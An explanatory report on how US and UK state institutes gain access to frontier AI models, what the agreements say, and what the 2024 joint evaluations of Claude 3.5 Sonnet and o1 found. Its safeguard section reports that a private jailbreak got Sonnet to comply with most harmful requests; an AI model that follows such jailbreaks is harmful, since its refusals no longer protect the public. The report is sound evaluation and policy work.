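# Model access agreements and joint evaluations as indicators of state AI testing capacity

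## What access agreements, joint evaluations and testing capacity are

An access agreement is an arrangement, usually voluntary, under which an AI developer lets a government body test its models. The United States and the United Kingdom both rely on such agreements to examine the most advanced systems, often in pre-deployment evaluations, which take place before a model's public release. Some tests are joint evaluations, in which two or more state institutes examine the same model and coordinate their work or report together.

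Testing capacity is what a state body can find out about a model with the access, staff, tests, computing power, time and legal authority it has. Outsiders rarely see this capacity directly, but governments announce access agreements and joint evaluations, so readers tend to treat the number of agreements as an indicator of how much a state can test.

### Why a government has to ask

Most leading American developers keep their best models closed. The weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up a model, stay on the developer's servers, and customers reach the model through an application programming interface (API): they send text in and get text back. Once a model is on sale, a government can open an account like anyone else. Before that day there is no account to open. (With an open-weight model the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run and test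 it.)

Testing a model through a paid account after its release is a poor substitute for an access agreement. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a commercial product's guardrails can hide what the underlying model can do, and that request limits can keep a tester from running enough trials for a statistically sound result. Any dangerous capabilities are also already available to the public by the time this testing starts.

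The Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* contrasts AI testing with car safety testing. The American road safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. It can buy the cars from a dealer, but unreleased AI models are not for sale, so testing them depends on the company's consent.

A legislature could require developers to give testers access to their models instead of requesting it. The US Congress had not done so by December 2026, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three proposed bills that would set up a federal testing regime with power to block dangerous models. British testers also work under voluntary agreements, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express), so a developer can refuse. Anthropic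 declined to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to the British testers before releasing it in September 2026, as *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (ITPro) reported.

The American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. President Biden created it by executive order in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*). It was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, but most of its record dates from when it was called CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, assessing foreign systems, and leading unclassified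 evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons).

Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the idea to a meeting he held earlier that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out its move in July 2026 from the government's science and technology department to the Cabinet Office. UK AISI does research and does not certify anything. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's essay on its first year, described the science as too young for an outside test to give confident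 assurance that a system is safe.

The same essay records a memorandum of understanding with US AISI and the start of joint testing. The term "joint evaluation" doesn't specify how the two institutes divided the work. It could describe a case in which one institute ran every test and the other commented on the draft. Observers who hear of a joint evaluation will probably conclude that both states can test the model, and they may be right, but the term alone doesn't establish it.

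### The six parts of testing capacity

Access comes first because the other five depend on it, and the degree of access varies. UK AISI says it needs both the release version of a model and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. It also lists the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further), along with regular technical talks with the developer's staff, including the results of the developer's internal tests.

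Testing AI models takes subject experts as well as programmers. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help from a model, and it takes a biologist to judge whether an answer about a pathogen would work. State institutes have an advantage here because they can bring in colleagues who know about real threats from classified sources. The UK spends far more than the US. Its AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while the US institute, CAISI, gets about $10 million.

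Testers need to have test suites ready before they get access to a model. A suite may contain open-ended questions with marking schemes written by experts, or hacking puzzles in which the model must find a hidden string on a target computer. It also needs baseline scores from people or earlier models on the same tasks, because a score of 40 per cent is hard to interpret without them. UK AISI writes, reviews and approves its experiments in advance, including a draft of the report, so that testers can start when access opens. The institute found that a model's performance varied greatly from one area of cyber security to another, so suites need to cover a range of areas because a weak result in one does not show that the model is weak in the others.

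A state needs computing power even to test a closed model. The model runs on the developer's machines, but the state still has to run the simulated networks that the model attacks, and the developer's quota may cap the number of attempts. To test an open-weight model, the state needs its own processors for everything.

The time evaluators have with a model limits which tests they can run. UK AISI described three tiers of testing, which it called an ideal still in progress. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, manual probing takes one to two weeks, and full red-teaming or studies with human participants can take several more. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators, including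 UK AISI, had about a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time for automated tests but little more.

Authority is the legal power to demand a model or documents about it, or to delay a release when the test results are bad. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer can ignore the tester's advice. CAISI lacked permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

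A country can have good access to a model without the capacity to test it well, as an invented example shows. Norland signs an access agreement, and ten working days before a release the developer gives Norland's new institute an account on a version of the model with the refusals removed. The institute has four engineers and no biologist, so it can ask the model about pathogens but cannot judge the answers. It has no tests of its own and borrows a public question set that may have been in the model's training data. It can run only ten attempts at each hacking task. Suppose the model can carry out a certain attack once in fifty attempts on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82 per cent. With 200 attempts, the chance that all fail would be under 2 per cent. The engineers truthfully report that they saw no successful attack,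 and since no law makes the developer wait for a second round of testing, it releases the model.

Two years later, Norland has sixty specialists, a private test suite and a large number of processors. The developer then lets the agreement lapse. Norland's count of agreements has fallen from one to zero, even though its institute became good at testing over the same period. The institute still cannot access the developer's next model before release.

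### Levels of access

"Access" in an announcement can mean anything from an ordinary account to an inspection of the model's insides. The table sets out six levels.

| Level | What the tester receives | A question it lets the tester answer |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Replies from the model on the developer's servers, with the public version's refusals and filters in place | How easily can a user talk the finished product into helping with a forbidden task? |
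| API with reduced safeguards | Replies from a version with refusals or filters weakened or removed | Could the model help plan a cyberattack if nothing held it back? |
| Reasoning traces and output probabilities | The working text that the model produces before its answer, and the probability it gives to each possible next word or word fragment | Did the model fail because it could not do the task, or because it declined to try? |
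| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model further on the tester's own data | Could an attacker bring out a hidden ability with a little extra training? |
| White-box access | The weights, the model's internal activity as it works, and the means to change both | Does the internal activity look different when the model gives a false answer? |
| Documents, training information and staff interviews | Records of the training data, safeguards and internal tests, and talks with the engineers | Did the developer's own tests find anything that contradicts the outside results? |

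The first five rows are ordered roughly from shallowest to deepest access. The last row is separate because a tester can have all the documents without access to the weights, or the weights without the documents. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) named this last kind of access "outside-the-box", alongside the older software-testing terms black-box (inputs and outputs only), grey-box (a limited view inside) and white-box (a full view inside).

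Researchers disagree on where the lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access fall. Charnock and colleagues count a helpful-only model and visible reasoning as black-box access, and output probabilities and fine-tuning on the tester's data as grey-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning outside the box, and the 2024 paper treats fine-tuning as part of white-box access. A government that announces "grey-box access" could therefore leave readers unsure whether its testers can fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues wrote their scheme because there was no common framework for describing access.

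In practice, most outside testers have the kinds of access listed near the top of the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes third-party access as often limited to a black-box API and dependent on the developer's discretion. CAISI seems to have somewhat better access. NIST's announcement of CAISI's May 2026 agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, but it does not name the models or say how many there were.

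Developers may limit testers' access because a skilled tester can work out parts of a model's design from its output probabilities, and because a version without refusals would help an attacker if it leaked. But tools that require deeper access have revealed behaviour that question-and-answer testing missed. One compromise is "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any analysis on the model through the developer's systems but cannot copy the weights.

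### What a count of agreements can and cannot measure

An indicator is valid when it rises and falls with the thing it stands for and there is some reason for the two to move together. The UK AI Security Institute cannot safely test whether a model would help someone cause a mass-casualty attack, so it tests models on a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. It holds that testers must then validate the substitute with clear evidence and help from experts in the field. A count of agreements also needs validating, by comparing it with what institutes could do in cases where enough information is public.

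There is a good case for counting access agreements, because they are public, dated and comparable at least in kind. For example, readers can compare the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The alternative measures also have problems, since budgets cover much besides testing and test results may never be published.

The number of access agreements is also more than a correlate of testing capacity. Without access, nobody outside the company can test an unreleased closed model, so a state with no agreement and no law to compel access has no pre-deployment testing capacity for such models, however good its scientists are. A developer also has reason to be selective about who sees its unreleased product. UK AISI uses code names for each company and exercise, and restricts information to the staff who need it. A signed agreement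 is therefore some evidence that the developer trusted the institute with secrets. It is weaker evidence that the institute can test well, since a company may also sign to please a government.

A state with no agreements probably cannot test closed, unreleased models, but the number of agreements is a weaker guide to how much testing a state can do. One agreement shows that a test could happen, but five do not show five times the capacity. The count also has a ceiling. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that "every major U.S. frontier AI lab" was taking part in voluntary pre-release testing. Once every developer being counted has signed, the number cannot rise even if CAISI doubles its staff, and it need not fall if half the staff leave.

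An observer who relies on the count can make two errors. One is to assume that a state with a signed agreement tests models thoroughly when it lacks the capacity to do so, as in Norland's first year. This error is the more tempting of the two because of how agreements are announced. NIST's text of May 2026, for example, mentions evaluation before public release but does not give the testing window or the number of testers.

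The opposite error is to infer from a lack of agreements that a state cannot test any models. Open-weight models are the clearest counterexample. NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation by CAISI of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and CAISI later assessed another, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI did not need the developer's permission for either test, and a count of agreements would include neither.

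## The August 2024 US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

On 29 August 2024, NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that US AISI had signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. These were the first American access agreements. A memorandum of understanding sets out how the parties intend to work together, usually without creating legally enforceable duties.

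NIST said that each memorandum "establishes the framework" for US AISI to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. US AISI planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. NIST updated its web page on the agreements in February 2025, after the change of president, but the sentences on access and research match its 2024 bulletin.

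FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* says the memoranda "go deeper" than the voluntary safety commitments that 16 companies had already made to the Biden administration, because they let the government examine the models themselves. FedScoop also reports that UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with US AISI under an arrangement between the two institutes. A count of US agreements would miss this test, even though it gave US AISI results on a leading model when it had no access agreement of its own.

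### What NIST left out

NIST did not say how many models the companies would hand over, or who decides whether a model is "major". It is unclear whether the term covers small, cheap versions of models, updates to old ones, or any models a developer runs only inside the company. SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing the deal more broadly as "pre-release testing of our future models". He may have meant that the deal covered every future model, or he may just have been writing loosely on social media.

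The timing is also vague. NIST wrote of access before "public release", while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told FedScoop that the institute would test models before "widespread deployment". These can be different events. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) recounts that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic instead gave it to selected private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. A clause tied to public release might never set a deadline for testing such a model, even with outsiders already using it.

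NIST also did not give a number of days. Ball and Frazier suggested in May 2026 that developers might agree to testing two or three weeks before general release, and said such a period could become standard practice. That is some evidence that no fixed window was standard by then, though a memorandum could contain an undisclosed one.

NIST did not say how much access US AISI would have to the models. It promised the developers feedback, but did not say whether US AISI could publish its results or whether a company could remove passages first. It named no consequence for a company that refuses to hand over a model.

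### The texts and their legal force

Neither US AISI nor the companies appear to have published the memoranda. Anyone can request records from a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, and at least two requesters have asked NIST for records of the institute's work, but neither named the memoranda. The journalist Todd Feathers, in *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, requested papers from meetings of the institute's consortium, a wider group of companies and other organisations. The conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF, 2025) asked for the institute's communications with consortium members about "misinformation", bias and similar subjects. It also asked for all other institute documents containing those terms up to 20 January 2025, which could in principle include a memorandum that mentioned "harmful bias". A direct request for the memoranda might produce only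 a heavily redacted copy, because the act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information.

Without the texts of the agreements, researchers have had to rely on NIST's press release. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a study of what the new institutes do, lists the two agreements among the institutes' partnerships and cites the press release as its source. A later study that relied on this one for the agreements would have no information about their terms beyond what the press release contains.

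The day after the announcement, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as "non-legally binding". The term "memorandum" usually implies this, and the description is probably right about the promise of access. But it is a reporter's description, and a memorandum can still contain some binding clauses. For example, a company handing over an unreleased product would have good reason to want a binding confidentiality clause.

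Jackson contrasted the memoranda with SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI that would have penalised developers for violations. The state legislature passed it the same week NIST announced the agreements, and Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed it. Altman wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", which Jackson took as a dig at the bill. A company that expects regulation might sign a voluntary agreement partly to show that a law is unnecessary. This motive would not make the tests worse, but it makes a signature weaker evidence that the company is willing to accept unwelcome results.

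If a developer refused, the government would probably struggle to compel it. Ball and Frazier considered three laws a president might try to use. They quickly dismissed the Communications Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act because both would need stretched readings that courts would be unlikely to accept. The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most plausible of the three. It lets a president pay for producing critical materials, gather information about the country's industrial base, and make companies prioritise defence contracts. Ball and Frazier argue that none of these powers is well suited to forcing a company to disclose a model. The power to gather information comes closest, since it covers inspecting a firm's records and property, but they read it as a way to find weak points in supply chains.

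Ball and Frazier note that President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require AI model testing. The companies signed the memoranda in August 2024, while that requirement was in force, and the memoranda remained in effect after President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. Even without the requirement, a developer that skipped federal testing would look reckless if criminals then used its model in an attack. Ball and Frazier expect fear of such bad publicity to keep companies cooperating.

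### A coding sheet for access agreements

The coding sheet below, a form for recording the same facts about every case, has a row for each of seven terms that affect what a tester can do. "Known" means a party to the agreement has stated the term clearly. "Partly known" means a party has given only part of it, or the information comes from someone else. The two memoranda share a sheet because NIST described them in the same words, although their texts may differ.

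| Term | What to record | Public information on the August 2024 memoranda | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Who signed | US AISI and OpenAI; US AISI and Anthropic | Known |
| Bindingness | Whether a court could enforce any of it | Jackson calls the memoranda non-binding; no text is public | Partly known |
| Trigger | Which models the developer must offer, and who decides | "Major new models", without a definition | Partly known |
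| Timing | When access starts and how long it lasts | Before and after public release; no number of days | Partly known |
| Depth | Which level of access the tester gets | None | Unknown |
| Publication | Who may publish results, and who may cut them | None | Unknown |
| Termination | How a party can leave, and what follows a refusal | None | Unknown |

Only one of the seven rows is fully known, the one showing that two companies signed. A count of "two agreements" uses only that row and leaves out the other six, three of which are partly known.

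Two very different hypothetical memoranda would both fit what NIST announced in August 2024, and each would add one to the count of agreements. The first might require the developer to offer every model above a set size, with its safeguards removed, 20 working days before release, and let the institute publish whatever it finds. The second might cover only the models that the developer chooses, give the institute an ordinary API account for two days, bar it from publishing anything, and let the developer end the arrangement at any time by email. If each of the six rows below "parties" had two possible settings, a single agreement could take 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, forms.

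The rows also affect each other. If the developer decides which models are "major", it can avoid a test without refusing one by classifying the model as minor. The institute might not hear of the model until its release, and the public would see no breach of the agreement. A researcher who found a strict penalty for refusal in the termination row would need to check the trigger row before giving the penalty much weight.

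Later events can fill in some rows, but the inferences require care. US AISI and UK AISI published reports on two models before the end of 2024, so the memoranda evidently did not rule out publication. But the companies may have agreed to each report separately, and US AISI may have had no right to publish if a company objected. The publication row therefore stays marked "unknown" until someone discloses the clause.

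### From the 2024 terms to the 2026 terms

The work continued after a new president took office and the institute was renamed. NIST (2025) reported in September that CAISI, working with UK AISI, had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security problems in their systems. The companies then described the resulting fixes in their own blog posts.

When NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, it disclosed that the earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic had been renegotiated. The new terms were meant to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. A spokesperson confirmed that the two earlier deals were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", as quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

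NIST did not say when the renegotiation took place. The White House published the Action Plan in July 2025, so the parties probably settled the new terms between then and May 2026. The security work that NIST reported in September 2025 could have taken place under the old or the new terms. According to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, American officials did not say what changes they had negotiated.

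The stated purpose of the agreements changed. In 2024 NIST presented them as a way to advance the science of AI safety "across a range of risk areas". In 2026 it emphasised national security and the government's understanding of international competition in AI. If the new terms follow this shift, CAISI may have gained access for cyber and weapons tests while losing it for other kinds of research. Alternatively, it may have kept all its earlier access and gained more.

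A new coding sheet for May 2026 would differ only a little from the first. The depth row could move to "partly known" because of NIST's statement about models with reduced safeguards. But NIST was describing CAISI's agreements in general, so OpenAI and Anthropic may not both supply such models. Publication and termination would stay unknown, and the count for these two companies would still be two, as it was before the renegotiation.

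The terms can also change in practice while the text stays the same. The word "major" covers different models as the technology advances, and a signatory can come under new instructions. By November 2026 the White House had asked officials at the renamed institute to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In 2024 NIST had promised to prepare its feedback in close collaboration with the British institute. Two years later the White House wanted an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

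For these reasons every coding sheet needs a date. A test result from 2024 is evidence of what the institute could do under the first set of terms, but it may not have been able to run the same test under the second. More recent terms are no easier to check. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* the following month.

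### A testing programme or a statement of intent

The agreements can be read as the start of a real testing programme. They turned general commitments into arrangements between a named institute and two named companies, and joint tests followed within months. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends an AI safety treaty, cites those tests as proof that audits by public bodies are viable. The security fixes of 2025 are further evidence, since the companies changed their products because of the work. The parties also renegotiated the arrangement when they could presumably have let it lapse.

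The agreements can also be read as a statement of intent. NIST wrote in August 2024 that the memoranda set up a framework for receiving access. Elizabeth Kelly, then the institute's director, called the agreements "just the start" and said she looked forward to "beginning" the technical work. None of this committed a company to a particular model, date or level of access. The later tests were possible because the companies cooperated. They might have done so without a memorandum, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the British.

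A dispute over a release would be the best evidence for deciding between the two readings. For example, CAISI might ask for two more weeks with a model that the developer wanted to release the next day. If the developer waited because of the memorandum, the agreement would have given the state some power over the release, but if it went ahead without consequence, the agreement would have relied only on the company's goodwill. No such dispute between CAISI and either company appears to be public.

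The evidence so far suggests that testing took place, but that the companies did not have to allow it. In August 2024 observers had only the announcement, so they should have treated the agreements as a statement of intent until the first test reports came out that November and December.

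## The joint UK–US tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1

US AISI and UK AISI published their first joint evaluation on 19 November 2024, less than three months after the American memoranda. It covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October under the same name as its June model. On 18 December the institutes published a second report, on o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December. That model works through a problem at length before answering. Before each release, the institutes tested the model and gave the developer their first findings.

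Newer models overtook these two long ago, but the reports are still useful because they describe, sometimes task by task, what two state institutes were able to do with a new model in late 2024.

### What "joint" meant

Each institute did its own testing. In their o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say they ran independent tests and worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. Their shorter public account of the earlier test, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, describes "separate but complementary tests". The trade publication MLex called the testing "parallel" and put "joint" in quotation marks in its headline, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

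The cooperation affected the methods. Both institutes built their test software on the same simple design and compared the new model with mostly the same older models. US AISI ran its hacking and software tests in Inspect, an open-source framework that UK AISI had released earlier that year. The clearest case of sharing was in the tests of Sonnet's safeguards, for which UK AISI gave US AISI a private jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse) that it had written against the June version of Sonnet. The institutes came closest to repeating each other's work when they both tried this jailbreak on the upgraded model with requests from the same public collection.

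| Domain | US AISI's tests | UK AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark (1,166 questions) | Unpublished |
| Cyber security | Cybench, a public benchmark of 40 hacking challenges | 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them privately developed and 15 from a public competition |
| Software and AI development | Nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark in which the model has to improve another AI model | A mixed suite of software, machine-learning and reasoning tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR, a non-profit evaluator |
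| Safeguards (Sonnet only) | Four jailbreaks, with requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests | Several jailbreaks, with requests from HarmBench, from UK AISI's own AgentHarm and from a private set about crime |

According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, OpenAI and Anthropic objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American tests. However, two different suites cover more ground than one.

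The two reports probably do not cover all the joint work of 2024. In November, UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* mentioned "several joint testing exercises" with the US government since April, when the two institutes signed an agreement with each other. At most one joint evaluation had been published by that November.

### How the institutes ran the tests

Staff first ran the model on a development set, a group of practice tasks that would not count towards the results. They read the output by hand, looking for problems unrelated to the model's ability, such as a tool that timed out or an instruction that was easy to misread. They changed the prompts and the software environment to fix these problems, then ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and wrote the report.

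With o1, some faults remained after the first full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks, fixed more faults and ran the full set again.

The institutes kept the practice tasks separate from the test tasks because if staff adjusted a prompt until the model solved a particular test task, its score on that task would no longer show how well it handles new ones. However, they did make a few corrections after seeing test results. UK AISI fixed a tool that kept timing out in the Sonnet test, and gave credit by hand where the model had found the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format.

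Most of the tests used the model as an agent, which means that it could take a series of actions on a computer. In the hacking challenges it had to find the hidden string, or "flag". The agent works in a loop:

1. The testers' software sends the model the task, a description of the available tools, and a record of everything it has done so far.
2. The model replies with its next action, for example a command to list the files in a folder.
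3. The software runs that command on an isolated virtual computer and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop starts again, and continues until the model submits the flag or runs out of steps.

On Cybench, US AISI stopped each attempt after 100 messages. The limit hardly mattered for Sonnet, since halving it would have lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point. But o1 kept solving tasks at message counts where the older models had mostly levelled off, so a higher limit might have raised its score.

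The institutes reported many results as Pass@N, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of N attempts. Pass@1 is the average success rate on a single attempt. As in the Norland example, repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If a model solves a task one time in ten on average and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts (Pass@10) is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 per cent.

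Pass@10 counts a task as solved whether the model succeeds in one of ten attempts or in all ten. This is a suitable measure when an attacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked and can easily try again, but Pass@1 is the better guide when a failed attempt would set off an alarm. On Cybench, o1 scored 45 per cent at Pass@10 and about 35 per cent at Pass@1.

### The main results

The table gives the headline scores in per cent. "Best older model" is the comparison model that scored highest in each row. In December, the comparison models included the upgraded Sonnet.

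| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model (November) | o1 | Best older model (December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, Pass@10 (US) | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" tasks, Pass@10 (UK) | 90 | 82 | 79 | 90 |
| Hacking, "apprentice" tasks, Pass@10 (UK) | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| MLAgentBench, average score (US) | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
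| General reasoning (UK) | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

UK AISI's experts rated each hacking task by the skill a person would need to solve it. A technical non-expert is someone like a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and an apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in the field. US AISI and UK AISI give two scores for o1 on the apprentice tasks, 46 per cent in one passage and 36 per cent in others. The lower figure is probably right, because US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* repeats it. But 36 per cent cannot be a share of the 13 apprentice tasks the report mentions, since four tasks would be 31 per cent and five would be 38. Five out of 14 would fit, and six out of 13 would give the best older model's score of 46 per cent. The apparent ten-point gap between o1 and that model may therefore reflect a difference of only one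 task.

US AISI's biology questions covered laboratory work, such as interpreting DNA sequences, planning how to clone a gene and finding the fault in a protocol. The people who set the human baseline for the sequence and cloning questions had used software tools, so US AISI gave the models similar ones. With these tools, the upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than PhD-level experts on the sequence questions. It did worse than the experts on cloning, protocols and scientific figures. o1 matched the experts at reading tables but did worse on the other four sets of questions. However, it also matched them on cloning when US AISI asked it each of the 33 questions twenty times and took its most frequent answer.

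For the o1 test, US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the models had to give their own answer instead of choosing from a list. Scores mostly fell, so the models had probably got some of the original questions right by ruling out wrong options, which does not help someone working in a laboratory.

The safeguard tests had the clearest outcome. Without being adapted to the upgraded Sonnet, the private British jailbreak got it to comply with 78 per cent of UK AISI's HarmBench requests on a single attempt and 98 per cent within five. The jailbreak did not make the model noticeably less capable, as accuracy on harmless science questions fell only from 60.6 to 60.1 per cent. When UK AISI gave Sonnet harmful tasks to carry out with tools, a simple template raised its compliance from 13 to 84 per cent. US AISI tried four jailbreaks, and with each one at least half of the answers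 scored 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of helpfulness.

Both institutes used an AI model to grade the answers, so these figures depend on the graders' accuracy. For each combination of model, question set and jailbreak, UK AISI's staff checked at least 80 answers that its grader had marked as compliant, and agreed with over 90 per cent of its decisions. US AISI compared its grader's scores with staff scores on 50 answers. The scores matched exactly on 32 answers and were within one point on 47. This is accurate enough to support the broad finding that the safeguards were easy to get around, but it is a weak basis for ranking two jailbreaks with similar scores.

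### Whether 45 per cent beats 35

In the o1 report, o1 solved 18 of the 40 Cybench tasks (45 per cent), compared with 14 (35 per cent) for the best older models.

US AISI and UK AISI attach a standard error to each score, which estimates how much the score would typically vary if the testers had drawn a different set of similar tasks. For a score of *p* on N tasks, their formula comes to √(*p*(1 − *p*) / (N − 1)). This gives √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or 8.0 percentage points, for o1 and 7.6 points for the older models.

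Suppose first that the two scores came from independent samples of tasks. The standard error of the gap would then be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points, which is larger than the gap. A rough 95 per cent range would run from a 12-point lead for the older model to a 32-point lead for o1, so the test would not clearly separate the two.

But the models attempted the same 40 tasks, so this treatment throws information away. A hard task is hard for both models, and much of the variation in their scores is shared. A paired comparison removes it by looking only at the tasks that one model solved and the other did not. US AISI's results allow this, because o1 solved every task that any of the older models solved. Two of those models, the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview (an early release of o1), tied for best with 14 tasks. Against either of them, the results divide as follows:

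| | Older model solved it | Older model failed |
|---|---|---|
| o1 solved it | 14 | 4 |
| o1 failed | 0 | 22 |

The models' results differed on only four tasks, and o1 did better on all four. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to do better on any of these tasks, so the chance of o1 doing better on all four would be (1/2)<sup>4</sup>, or 6.25 per cent. The chance of either model doing better on all four would be 12.5 per cent. This comparison gives stronger evidence for o1 than the independent calculation does, but both probabilities are still above the conventional 5 per cent threshold.

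o1 solved 18 tasks, including three that none of the older models solved, even though those models had 40 attempts at each task between them and o1 had ten. All three involve breaking codes. o1 solved one of them, called "Permuted", in every attempt, which is unlikely to be luck. It solved another three times and the last one only once. It also solved a web-hacking task called "motp" only once, while one of the older models solved it six times. If o1's true success rate is 10 per cent per attempt on each of the two tasks it solved once, it would more likely than not fail to solve at least one of them in a repeat of the whole test.

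So o1 was probably somewhat better than its predecessors at this kind of puzzle, and most of the evidence comes from cryptography. UK AISI's results make a general advance in hacking ability look less likely. On its tasks for finding and exploiting software flaws, o1 solved none that all the older models had failed, and the upgraded Sonnet scored higher than o1 on the easier ones. Someone with only the American results might have concluded that o1 was better at hacking in general, which is the best argument in the two reports for having a second institute with different tests.

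### The same model a month later

The upgraded Sonnet is the subject of the first report and a comparison model in the second. Anthropic did not release a new version in between, so any change in the model's scores must come from chance or from changes in the tests.

The upgraded Sonnet's Cybench score rose only from 13 tasks to 14. Its score on UK AISI's apprentice tasks rose from 36 to 46 per cent, perhaps partly because the number of tasks at that level fell from 14 to 13. Its MLAgentBench score fell from 57 to 49 per cent. The December average leaves out one of the nine tasks, but this does not explain the fall, because on the other eight the upgraded Sonnet still dropped from about 58 to 49 per cent. The June version of Sonnet dropped from about 44 to 30 per cent on the same eight tasks.

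These changes are as large as most of the gaps between models in either report. US AISI had altered the rules of MLAgentBench in the meantime, allowing 100 messages per attempt instead of 60 and limiting the total time the model's tools could run. US AISI and UK AISI also say that they had tuned their agents in November to work particularly well with the two versions of Sonnet, and in December they adapted them to o1. Tuning the agent to the new model helps avoid underestimating it, but also biases the comparison with older models in its favour. The institutes acknowledge that the standard errors do not include this effect.

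A single score from a state institute therefore measures the model and the test setup together. The institutes could reliably detect large differences, such as the gap between a bare request and a jailbreak, but could not reliably rank two models that were ten points apart.

### Borrowed tests and private tests

All of US AISI's published suites were public benchmarks that university researchers and others had written. Its staff improved them by fixing faulty tasks, rewriting unclear instructions and adding tools, which takes skilled engineers. But anyone with an account and some computing power could have run Cybench on o1 the day after the model's release. Early access mainly allowed US AISI to give OpenAI the results before the public had the model.

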